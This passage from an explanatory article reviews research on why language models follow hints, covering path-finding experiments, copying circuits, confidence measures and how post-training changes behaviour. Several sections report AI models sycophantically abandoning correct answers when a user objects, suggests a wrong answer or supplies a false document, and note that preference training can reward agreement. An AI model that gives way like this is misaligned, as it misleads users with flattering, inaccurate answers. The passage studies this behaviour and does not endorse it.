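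To remove the look-up, Bachmann and Nagarajan used "teacherless" training. They replaced the answer in the model's input with identical placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. As the table shows, GPT-2 large then solved several graph shapes almost perfectly, including the difficult first step. For one shape, they tracked individual nodes and found that the model learned the later ones first, as expected if it was working backwards.

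This method doesn't always work, however. The small transformer solved only the simplest shape, and Mamba solved none. In most of the failures, the models couldn't even learn the training examples. Training on the reversed path was more reliable, since a model that writes the path from the goal to the start never has to choose between paths. This shows that the models can trace a path backwards if the training text includes each step.

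In another experiment, GPT-2 large had to predict only the first step, with no later nodes to look up, and it still did no better than chance. The first step is therefore hard to learn by itself, which rules out the idea that the look-up interferes with a step the model would otherwise learn. The look-up matters because it takes away the help that the later nodes could have given in learning that step.

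The researchers also found that a small transformer needed fewer examples to learn three-digit addition when the answer was hidden than with standard training. They suspect that the first digits of a sum help to predict the rest. For instance, if the sum of two single digits starts with 1, the next digit is more likely to be small. Teacher forcing may therefore slightly reduce the pressure to learn addition even in text without a hint, because the answer's own first digits are a partial hint. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) makes a related argument about an even simpler task, in which a model names two siblings and then their parent. A model trained on the next token learns to predict the second sibling directly from the first, although it would be more natural to choose the parent first.

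### Disputes over the cause

Later researchers reproduced the failure but disagree about how much of it the look-up explains. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, confirmed that small transformers fail even when they have to predict only the first step. But when the prompt named the start and goal before the graph and listed each path's connections in order, an ordinary small transformer learned the task in all 11 runs for every number of paths from two to five. The look-up was still available, so it can't be enough on its own to cause the failure. However, the new prompt also makes the task much easier, because the model can find the first step by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

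In a second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) went back to connections in random order and found several other ways to make the task learnable with standard training. One was to mix graphs with different path lengths, and another was to sometimes ask for a node partway along a path instead of the end. Neither removes the look-up. According to Frydenlund, these methods all provide easier versions of the problem, from which the model can build up to the full one. They show that the failure can be avoided, but they all worked less well as the graphs grew, so they don't show that avoiding it is easy.

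The number of steps matters too. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained small transformers to output only the first step. The models succeeded on paths with three nodes after the centre but failed abruptly at four, the length of the shortest paths in the original experiments. Much larger models got only a little further. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five nodes after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. But models trained to write out the backward path first could solve graphs that required 20 steps after just 20 training updates.

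Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested the look-up explanation with a graph that branches at every node on the way to the goal. The previous node no longer determines the next one, so the model can't use the look-up. Standard training stayed at 50% accuracy on the original two-path star regardless of the amount of data, but on the branching graph it improved with more data and larger models. This is good evidence that the look-up does harm. However, models trained to predict several tokens at once still did better in most cases, so the look-up doesn't explain the whole disadvantage of training on the next token alone.

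Where the graph is stored also matters. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes models that memorised the connections of one fixed graph instead of reading a new one in each prompt. The models then found paths to nodes that had not been goals in training, even in very large graphs. They had learned representations of the nodes that reflect how far apart the nodes are in the whole graph, which turns a long chain of steps into something closer to a single comparison. Nagarajan also helped design the original task, so critics of the original result aren't the only ones pointing out its limits.

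Changing only the training text can help. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept *teacher forcing* but inserted a later part of the path, between special markers, before the first step. The model can't find the first inserted node by look-up, because the node before it on the path isn't in the answer yet. On graphs with two, five and twenty paths of five nodes each, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, even when the model answered without writing an insertion. With two paths of ten nodes each, accuracy stayed near 50% unless the model first wrote an insertion itself, which raised it to 91%.

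These experiments are consistent with the observation that a model can learn to look up most of an answer and never learn the computation behind it. But this happens only if the computation takes several internal steps and the training text lacks easier cases that would teach those steps separately.

### Why models learn to compute anyway

Ordinary training text contains many easier cases. It has single-digit sums as well as long ones, and many of them come with no answer to copy. Even a text that repeats an answer has to state it a first time. If a textbook says "57 + 39 = 96, so the answer is 96", the model can copy only the second 96. The first one still provides the full training signal for computing the sum.

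Suppose nine sums in ten come with a correct hint and, as in the invented figures above, each gives a gradient push of 0.05. Together they contribute 0.45, while the one sum without a hint contributes 0.90, twice as much. Hints would have to be extremely common to remove most of the pressure to compute.

On Latent Space, Ameisen said that models probably also learn in pretraining to plan a poem's rhymes, since knowing the rhyme word helps predict the line that leads up to it. The training that rewards copying therefore also rewards more elaborate processing when there is nothing to copy.

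Errors in the training text add to the pressure. If 5 out of 100 hints are wrong and the model copies them all, the 95 correct ones give a total push of about 4.75 towards the right answer, and the 5 wrong ones give about 4.95. Each wrong hint also adds about 4.6 to the loss, as much as 90 correct ones. The model will still copy, because a hint that is right 95% of the time should get a probability of about 0.95 if the model can't check it. But the errors reward any way of telling good hints from bad ones. The model could compute the answer, or it could check only the hint's rough size or last digit, which may be easier to learn.

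Frydenlund tried something similar on the path-star task by replacing some of the correct nodes in the model's input with random ones. Looking up the connection from a random node gives the wrong continuation, so the look-up was no longer reliable, and the model learned to solve small graphs. But masking some of the nodes worked about as well, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the errors themselves.

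The path-star task is also artificial in ways that make the failure more likely. The node numbers have no meaning, each model is trained on graphs of only one size, and the look-up is always right during training. Frydenlund doubts that the problem extends to tasks that don't require reconstructing a graph from shuffled connections. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it might affect story writing, where an author has to plan the ending before the beginning, but they say it's unclear whether ordinary text generation suffers from the same failure.

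The path-star task also differs from a chat with a hint in a more basic way, because a model that fails on it has never learned to find the first step, so no computing circuit competes with the look-up. The size of the push doesn't determine whether such a circuit develops. The first step gets a push of about 0.5 while a model is guessing between two paths, yet the models didn't learn it. The cosine of 23423 may be a similar case. Pretraining text surely gives models some push to compute cosines, but the calculation may take too many internal steps for a model to learn it from answers alone, in which case using a hint is the best it can do.

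The sum 57 + 39 is different, because models do learn to add two-digit numbers. The training argument explains why such a model would also have a circuit that copies the hint, 86. But it gives no reason to expect that circuit to be stronger, because training has also pushed the model towards the correct answer whenever a similar sum appeared without a hint or with a wrong one.

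## When hint-following is learned and what later training changes

The training argument explains why a base model should contain copying circuits, but not when they appear or what they compete with at that point. Some developers release *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can run the same test at each stage. Researchers can also compare a base model with the assistant built from it to see whether post-training creates hint-following or only adjusts it.

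### Copying before suppression

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested checkpoints of the Pythia models on unfinished sentences that name two people, one of them twice. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", but a model that copies the repeated name prefers "John".

Choosing between the two names at random would give 50% accuracy. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy falls to 31.7% after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, then recovers to nearly 100%. Its general ability to predict text improves throughout, so the dip doesn't show up in the usual measure of training progress. Nine other training runs of the same model, each with a different random seed, data order or starting point, all had a dip too.

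To find the cause, the researchers used one set of prompts to pick out 21 of the model's 144 heads that worsened the choice at the low point. On new prompts, they replaced these heads' outputs with their averages on sentences without a repeated name. The margin for "Mary" over "John" rose by 0.80 in this model, and by 0.29 and 0.38 in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. When the researchers changed only the name that these heads read at the first "John", the heads began to support the new name, which is good evidence that they copy the name they read.

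In the finished model, another head attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit, much like the copy-suppression head in GPT-2. At the low point, this head gave that position less than 1% of its attention; 1,000 steps later, it gave 85%. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted only this head's finished parameters into the early model, the margin rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same transplant covered 68% and 41% of the distance.

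The order makes sense if suppression heads respond to a copied prediction, because they would have nothing to suppress until the model could copy. It could also come from the training data, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Because "Mary" is also in the prompt, a model can copy either answer, so the study shows when a model learns to suppress the wrong copy but not when it learns to compute the answer.

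### From copying to applying a rule

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, set copying against something closer to computing. Each prompt defines four made-up endings, such as "il" for small, "or" for big, "um" for one and "nak" for many. It then gives three of the four combinations and asks for the last:

small one gib → gib-il-um

small many vok → vok-il-nak

big one zud → zud-or-um

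big many wug → ?

Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example, "big one", gives "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

At each checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, the researchers blocked the final position's attention either to the misleading "um" in the example or to the word "many" in the question. Early in training, blocking "um" changed the margin between the two answers much more than blocking "many" did. This reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens, when the question came to have more influence than the example. But the model didn't pick the correct form from four options more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it needed about 3.6 trillion to write the form reliably without options.

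This order is common but not universal. Two other training series, OLMo-3-7B and Comma, clearly show it, while an older OLMo model switched back and forth. Many models never get past copying. Of 16 other series, 11 ended below the researchers' accuracy threshold. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the finished Pythia-12B prefers the copied answer and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B prefers the correct one.

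Yang and colleagues also tried to speed up the change. In a model with 360 million parameters, they penalised ten copying heads for attending to the misleading ending until that attention nearly vanished, but the model still never wrote the correct form. In a larger model, they replaced 3% of the training text with documents that define endings and then use them to answer questions. After 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share of the two answers' combined probability fell from 82% to nearly zero, and the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time. So weakening the copying circuit doesn't teach the model a computation it hasn't learned, which takes practice on problems that require it.

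Copying can also remain the dominant strategy in the long run. In the toy transformer that Singh and colleagues trained to label handwritten characters, copying eventually gave way to a strategy that relied more on memory. But copying persisted when the example in the prompt was the same drawing that the model had to label, rather than another drawing of the same character.

### Wrong hints in base models

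Ameisen bet that a model that uses hints after post-training already used them before it. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2022, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with a user's stated opinions. The blogger nostalgebraist then ran one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no such agreement.

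Part of the problem is that the number of changed answers depends on two things: how far the hint moves the model and how strongly the model favoured its own answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues measured them separately. If the margin is the logit of the model's own answer minus that of the hinted one, then

shift = margin without the hint − margin with the hint

The model can switch to the hinted answer only if the hint shifts the margin by at least its original size. To use invented figures, if a base model favours its own answer by 1 and the hint shifts that margin by 2, the model adopts the hinted answer. If the assistant built from it favours the same answer by 6 and the hint shifts that margin by 4, the assistant keeps its answer, even though the shift was twice as large.

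The researchers tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, from five model families, on four multiple-choice question sets. Wrong hints moved every base model towards the hinted option. Post-training made the models' margins two to twenty times larger, often with little change in accuracy. The post-trained models with the largest margins therefore changed their answers less often than their base models, although the hints moved them at least as far.

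Base models already gave more weight to some sources than others. For example, a professor's answer shifted them more than an answer from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind by Yao and colleagues, the base model matched the finished model trained from it in 196 of 200 cases.

The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses no answer, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, a hint from the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this bare mention, and a hint from a professor or the user added only about one logit to it. Much of the apparent deference in base models may therefore be a simpler tendency to repeat a letter from the prompt. Post-training increased the extra effect of a professor or the user to between two and four logits in three of the five groups, but left it about the same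 in the models built on Llama 3.1.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, also found that base models follow wrong hints. They tested 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions with two options. On questions that the base and post-trained versions of a model both answered correctly without pressure, the base versions switched to the wrong answer in 23.3% of cases and the post-trained versions in 16.3%. Again the main reason was that the post-trained versions had larger margins. There was no clear difference in how far the pressure moved the margins, relative to the spread of each model's own margins. Post-training made 6 of 23 models more vulnerable, though, and 5 of those had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

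### A conflicting result

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, examples with wrong labels and a fabricated earlier reply by the assistant. They counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the answer the cue favoured:

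| Model family | Switches by the base model | Switches by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts also depend on how many questions each model could answer in the first place, but the difference remains in the rates reported for OLMo-2. The base model switched its answer on 5.3% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 57.7% after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example replies.

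The distinction between margin and shift can't explain this result, though Yao and colleagues suggest that it explains much of the disagreement in this field. Base models have smaller margins, so they should switch more often than assistants, not less. A difference in the prompts seems a more likely explanation. Yao and colleagues ended theirs with "Answer:", which a base model can continue, and got similar results with and without chat formatting. Gupta and colleagues gave base models the same prompts they had written for assistants. The cues also differed, and only the user's suggested answer, the cue closest to a hint, was clearly detectable in the base models' activity. Running both sets of prompts on the same base models, with only the suggested answer as a cue, would show how much of the conflict between the two sets of results remains.

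The exception, Qwen, matters for the bet because the Latent Space host had proposed settling it with a later Qwen model. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining text for Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it. This may be why the base model follows cues as readily as an assistant, though the comparison can't test that. If that is the reason, a Qwen base model that follows hints would be weak evidence that models learn to do so from ordinary text.

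### The same circuits before and after

Chen and colleagues checked whether the opinion heads they had found in the Llama assistant also exist in its base model. Seven of the ten most important opinion heads were the same in both models, as were nine of the ten most important later heads, which retrieve an answer. At least part of this mechanism therefore existed before post-training. The comparison used the bare statement "The answer is (B)" as the hint, because a base model has no settled convention that "I" refers to the user. The result shows that a base model can follow a stated answer, but not that it defers to a person.

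The ten strongest opinion heads had more than twice as much effect in the assistant as in the base model, while the retrieval heads' effect barely changed. These effects are shares of the hint's total influence on the margin, so more of that influence runs through the opinion heads after post-training, but the hint itself isn't necessarily stronger. This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that hints shift the Llama assistant about as far as its base model.

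Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied a weaker cue, an irrelevant number. Before an estimation question, the prompt mentions a slot machine showing a number that is too low or too high. Nobody offers the number as an answer, so the model has no opinion to defer to. The number still shifted both base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and their assistant versions toward the matching option relative to the correct one.

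The researchers ranked the connections between components by how much they contributed to this effect and compared the top 5% before and after post-training. About 65% were the same. They then ran a prompt without the number, keeping only the top 5% at their normal values and replacing everything else with activity from the prompt with the number. For the low number in base Qwen, this preserved 92% of the difference between the two prompts, but only 29% when they used the assistant's top 5% instead. In the Llama assistant, the figure fell from 41% with its own connections to 17% with the base model's. Larger sets transferred better, and so did many of the circuits for high numbers. Post-training seems to keep the broad route but change which connections matter most, so a small circuit found in a base model may not explain the assistant.

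A model may represent sycophancy long before it is trained as an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found directions for traits such as sycophancy within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activations still changed its behaviour. But a base model can represent sycophantic text, which is common on the internet, without being sycophantic itself.

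### Giving way to a user

Deference is easier to separate from copying when the user objects but names no answer. Yao and colleagues let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They could test only three of the four base models this way, because the fourth stopped answering with a letter. The three mostly kept their correct answers. They gave up at most 20% of them at nearly every level of confidence, and almost none of those they had favoured most strongly. Every post-trained model gave up its answers more often than its base model did. The finished assistants gave up more than half of the answers they had favoured least.

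If the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched answers on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. After the reply, several of these models switched almost regardless of how strongly they had favoured their original answer. Of the base models, Llama switched on about half the questions, while Mistral kept the answers it had favoured most.

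For hints in the prompt, I expect Ameisen would win his bet with most models, because two broad comparisons and the shared opinion heads support him. If the results from Gupta and colleagues hold up with other prompts, his opponents would have four models they could win with. These experiments also mostly used knowledge questions with a one-letter answer, whereas the bet arose from a calculation written out in steps. Sapra's suspicion that post-training teaches a model to go along with the user looks right for objections in conversation. Both could be right, because copying an answer and giving way to a person can have different origins.

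### Why post-training might reward agreement

The best-known explanation is that people prefer replies that agree with them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and further training raises the assistant's expected reward. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data that Anthropic had collected. According to Yao and colleagues, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes ranked a well-written sycophantic reply above a correct one.

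*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a reward model can learn from such data that agreement is good, and that training against it can then amplify the bias. A standard result shows how. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, and β is the strength of the penalty. For the ideal model under this penalty, the log-odds of an agreeing reply over a correcting one change by

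(reward for agreeing − reward for correcting) / β

If the agreeing reply gets 0.2 more reward and β is 0.1, the log-odds of agreement over correction rise by 2, which multiplies the odds by about seven. A small bias in the reward can therefore have a large effect. If the reward model rewards accuracy more than agreement, the same formula makes correction more likely.

But preference data can't be the whole cause. Yao and colleagues found that the model in the Tülu 3 series gave way most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training, while OLMo-2 gave way more after every stage. The example replies used in supervised fine-tuning may already teach compliance, though the study can't show which ones do.

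Preference training can also pass on sycophancy when the data don't visibly reward it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined training that makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. In the setup used for OLMo-3-7B, different models write the two replies. The trained model tended to be more sycophantic when the model that wrote the preferred replies was more sycophantic relative to the one that wrote the rejected replies, even though the replies seemed neutral. Removing openly flattering replies from the data might therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

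### Training a model to ignore the hint

Post-training can also reduce hint-following. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a question that includes a wrong hint as they would without the hint. One of the two methods they compared was *bias-augmented consistency training*, which earlier researchers had developed. In this method, the model first answers the plain question, and training then makes it more likely to give that same reply when the prompt contains the hint.

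The other method, *activation consistency training*, works on the residual stream. If h(hinted) is the vector in the model being trained and h₀(plain) is the original model's vector for the plain question, training minimises the average of

‖h(hinted) − h₀(plain)‖²

over all layers and over the final stretch of tokens that the two prompts share. This resembles patching, except that the model learns to produce the patched activity itself. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, patching the whole prompt at every layer raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the hinted answer from 49% to 86%. After activation consistency training, the model reached 64%.

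Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally well in Gemma models and in Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a clear loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, but they worked in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on the replies moved the internal activity for hinted and plain prompts further apart, even though the model learned to answer both the same way. Apparently, a model can stop following a hint while its internal activity still reflects it.

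Neither method teaches a model to judge whether a hint is right. The training target is the model's own answer to the question without the hint, so a model that gets 57 + 39 wrong would learn to keep its wrong answer. The training hints were also all incorrect, so ignoring them was a good policy during training. But when a user corrects a real mistake, the model should take the hint seriously, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much.

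## What low confidence means and how it lets the hint win

Ideally, a model would follow a hint only when its own answer is likely to be wrong, because always ignoring hints would preserve its own mistakes and always following them would add the user's. The usual explanation of hint-following assumes that models do roughly this, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so on one easy square root and one cosine it could not compute. But researchers use "confidence" to mean at least four different things, and a model can have one without the others.

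### Four things called confidence

*Output probability* is the probability a model gives its answer when the prompt contains no hint. If a model is asked for 57 + 39 and gives 96 a probability of 0.98, its output probability is 0.98. Most studies use this measure because it requires only access to the logits.

*Circuit strength* is how much one circuit adds to the margin between two answers. A circuit can add a lot to an answer's logit without widening its margin over the other answer, as Haiku's last-digit path would with 96 and 86, which both end in 6. Output probability depends on all the circuits together, so it can be high even when the circuit that computes the answer is weak, for instance because the model has also memorised the answer.

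An *answerability signal* is activity inside the model that reflects whether it can answer a question at all, not which answer is right.

*Stated confidence* is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I'm fairly sure" or a rating of 4 out of 5. These statements may reflect its output probability, but they may also reflect how people usually write about the subject or what the prompt seems to call for.

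Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured two of these in four models, including GPT-4o, on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the output probabilities, then showed each model its own answer in a separate prompt and asked it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings correlated only loosely with the output probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4) and were worse at predicting whether an answer was right.

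In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, a linear formula applied to the model's activity just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in output probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. The researchers conclude that both measures only partly capture a richer internal signal.

Output probabilities also need correcting before they can be used to estimate accuracy. GPT-4o's were so extreme that Kumaran and colleagues had to divide its logits by 4.1, which would reduce a probability of 98% in a two-way choice to about 72%.

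### Why the same hint beats a weaker answer

The simplest mechanism needs no confidence signal, because a push of fixed size overturns a small margin but not a large one. Suppose the hint always adds 2.6, as in the invented example of 3 × 4, while the computing circuit adds 9.0 on a familiar problem, 3.0 on a harder one and 1.0 on one it can barely do. The hint wins only on the third. A researcher would find that the model follows hints when its confidence is low, even though the copying circuit did the same thing each time.

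An ideal predictor would behave in much the same way. Take a question with four options and a hint that names B. Suppose that such hints are right 70% of the time, and that wrong hints are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If B is correct, the chance of seeing this hint is 0.7. If A is correct, the chance is 0.1, and the same goes for C and D. By Bayes' rule, the predictor multiplies its own probability for each option by that option's chance of producing the hint, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

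| Correct option | Chance of the hint "B" | Confident: before | Confident: after | Unsure: before | Unsure: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 40% | 18% |
| B | 0.7 | 3.3% | 19% | 20% | 64% |
| C | 0.1 | 3.3% | 3% | 20% | 9% |
| D | 0.1 | 3.3% | 3% | 20% | 9% |

The confident predictor keeps A and the unsure one switches to B. Both are right to do so, so following a hint when unsure can be good prediction. Since pretraining rewards good prediction, it should reward this too.

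In logits, the hint moves the margin between B and A by the same amount in both cases:

log(0.7 / 0.1) = log 7 ≈ 1.95

So the hint also gives the ideal predictor a fixed push, which depends only on how reliable the hints are. Before the hint, A leads B by log 27 ≈ 3.3 for the confident predictor and by log 2 ≈ 0.7 for the unsure one, so a push of 1.95 toward B changes only the unsure predictor's answer. If errors are spread evenly, the predictor should switch when it gives its own answer a probability below 0.7, the reliability of the hint.

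The calculation also assumes that the predictor and the source of the hint make independent mistakes. If both tend to omit the carry, a hint of 86 is weaker evidence than the source's reliability suggests.

### How far a real model departs from the ideal

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested a model against this standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other latitude. The researchers made up this second model, so they could set its accuracy as they liked. In one condition, they replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx", so it had to answer again without seeing what it had chosen.

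With two options, an ideal predictor should switch when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's switching point, the confidence at which it changed its answer half the time, was much higher:

| Stated accuracy of the advice | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice that is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice is no better than chance and should have no effect. Gemma still switched to the advised answer more often than not unless its confidence in its own answer was above 0.77. In logits, its switching points correspond to pushes of about 1.2, 2.4 and 3.2, while the ideal pushes are 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The push of 1.2 from uninformative advice resembles the behaviour of the base models that moved towards an option merely because the prompt mentioned it.

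Gemma almost always switched below these points and rarely above them. This sharp change looks like a threshold rule, but a fixed push could also produce it. The researchers had to divide Gemma's logits by 3.3 to get realistic confidence figures, but the software picked answers using the original logits. A small difference in corrected confidence therefore meant a much larger difference in the margin that determined the answer.

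Advice against Gemma's answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while advice in favour changed it only about 1.1 times as much. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a special sensitivity to contradiction. Some of the asymmetry comes from measuring changes in probability, which can't rise above 1. Suppose a model is 80% confident, the advice is 80% accurate, and advice in either direction shifts the model's log-odds by twice the ideal amount. Opposing advice then lowers its confidence by 2.0 times the ideal amount, but supporting advice raises it by only 1.3 times. The observed gap is wider than that, so this limit probably isn't the whole explanation.

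Opposing advice also changed Gemma's answer much less often when its first answer was visible (39.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (85.0%). Gemma doesn't seem to treat the visible answer as just another hint to copy. On a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, it usually abandoned the displayed answer if the researchers had replaced it with the wrong one. And when they attributed the displayed answer to a different model, seeing it no longer made Gemma less likely to switch.

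### Features for "can't answer"

A model that is unsure can also decline to answer. To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer. The assistant apologised and said it could not find a definite record of a sports figure by that name. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

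The attribution graph for the apology contains two competing paths. In one, features for sports activate features that promote the name of a sport. In the other, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the opening of an apology. The second path outweighs the first, so the model declines to answer.

The "can't answer" features appear to be active by default. Features that respond to chat prompts in general activate them, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. The unfamiliar-name features also seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

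When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-entity and known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport (in one case, chess). When they inhibited the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt didn't make the model decline. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

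The signal can also wrongly indicate that the model has an answer when only the name is familiar. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined when asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. For the Karpathy question, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and strongly inhibiting them made the model decline.

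This circuit helps determine whether the model answers, but not whether it uses its own answer or a hint. If a user suggested that Batkin plays tennis, the hint might add support for "tennis" or weaken the "can't answer" features, but the researchers tested neither possibility. On the cosine problem without a hint, Haiku made up a value, so the default didn't prevent a guess. Cosines are a familiar topic, which may make the signal inaccurate, as Karpathy's name did.

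Experiments on Gemma 3 27B also provide causal evidence that confidence affects whether a model declines to answer. Kumaran and colleagues first repeated their 1,000 questions on GPT-4o with a fifth option for not answering. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time, and more often where its earlier output probability had been low. In Gemma 3 27B, they made a steering vector from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Without steering, the model declined 28.2% of the questions. Steering the model as far as they tried towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

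This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the researchers sorted the questions by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in the fifth option. The vector may therefore represent a tendency to decline as well as the uncertainty that leads to it.

### Documents that contradict the model

Most of the evidence that unsure models follow what the prompt tells them comes from experiments with misleading documents. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, each with a document in which they had altered the answer. GPT-4o switched to the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of the cases where it had answered correctly without the document. Claude Opus, the most resistant model at the time, did so in 31.3%.

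In every subject, models followed the document less often when the output probability of their own answer was higher. But the effect was small, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. If output probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the rate of following the document falls by 4 percentage points at a slope of −0.1 and by 18 at −0.45. The standard prompt also included an instruction to use the document. With a looser prompt that let GPT-4 use its own judgement, it followed the document less, and its output probability mattered more.

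Wu and colleagues then ranked GPT-4o's answers by probability, separately for those given with and without the document. For each question, they kept the answer that ranked higher in its set. This raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. If GPT-4o had already been weighing the two answers by confidence, the gain should have been much smaller. But GPT-4o may simply have been following the instruction to use the document.

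How wrong the document was also mattered. In one question, the correct maximum dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 milligrams, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20. It accepted a document that gave 45, but not one that gave 300. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same data to examine whether accepting a document depends on what the model knows. They sampled 32 answers to each question without a document and sorted the questions by how often the model was right.

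When a model reliably recalled a fact, it agreed with the document much less often as the error grew. For facts it rarely or never recalled, it still agreed more than 70% of the time, even when the error was extreme. One altered document dated a past census to 2106, which should look wrong even to someone who doesn't know the real date. A model's resistance to absurd values therefore seems to depend on having its own answer, not just on a general sense of what is plausible.

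More recent models show the same pattern, but only with certain prompts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 450 questions about facts ranging from famous to obscure. The paper measured fame by views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough stand-in for how often the fact appeared in a model's training data.

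When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude repeated the falsehood in 99.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 98.4%. In four of the five models, fame made almost no difference. The same sentence had less effect when it followed the model's own answer in a conversation. Claude then gave way in 85.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84.0%, and fame protected an answer in all five models. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, followed the false sentence on 84.6% of the obscure facts and 53.8% of the famous ones. (With a user's opinion, Yao and colleagues found the opposite order.)

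In a third version, the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, and they followed the false sentence in only 6% to 71% of cases. The models presumably recalled each fact equally well in all three versions. A model can therefore follow a false statement even when its confidence isn't low, and how much confidence matters depends on how the prompt presents the two answers.

### When models put their confidence into words

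In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata tested whether a model's stated confidence predicts whether it keeps its answer when a user challenges it. Eight models, some of them variants of each other, answered 200 questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. In the main condition, the prompt contained the model's earlier answer, followed by a message from a user who had found a source that disagreed. The model had to reason step by step, rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and then give its final answer.

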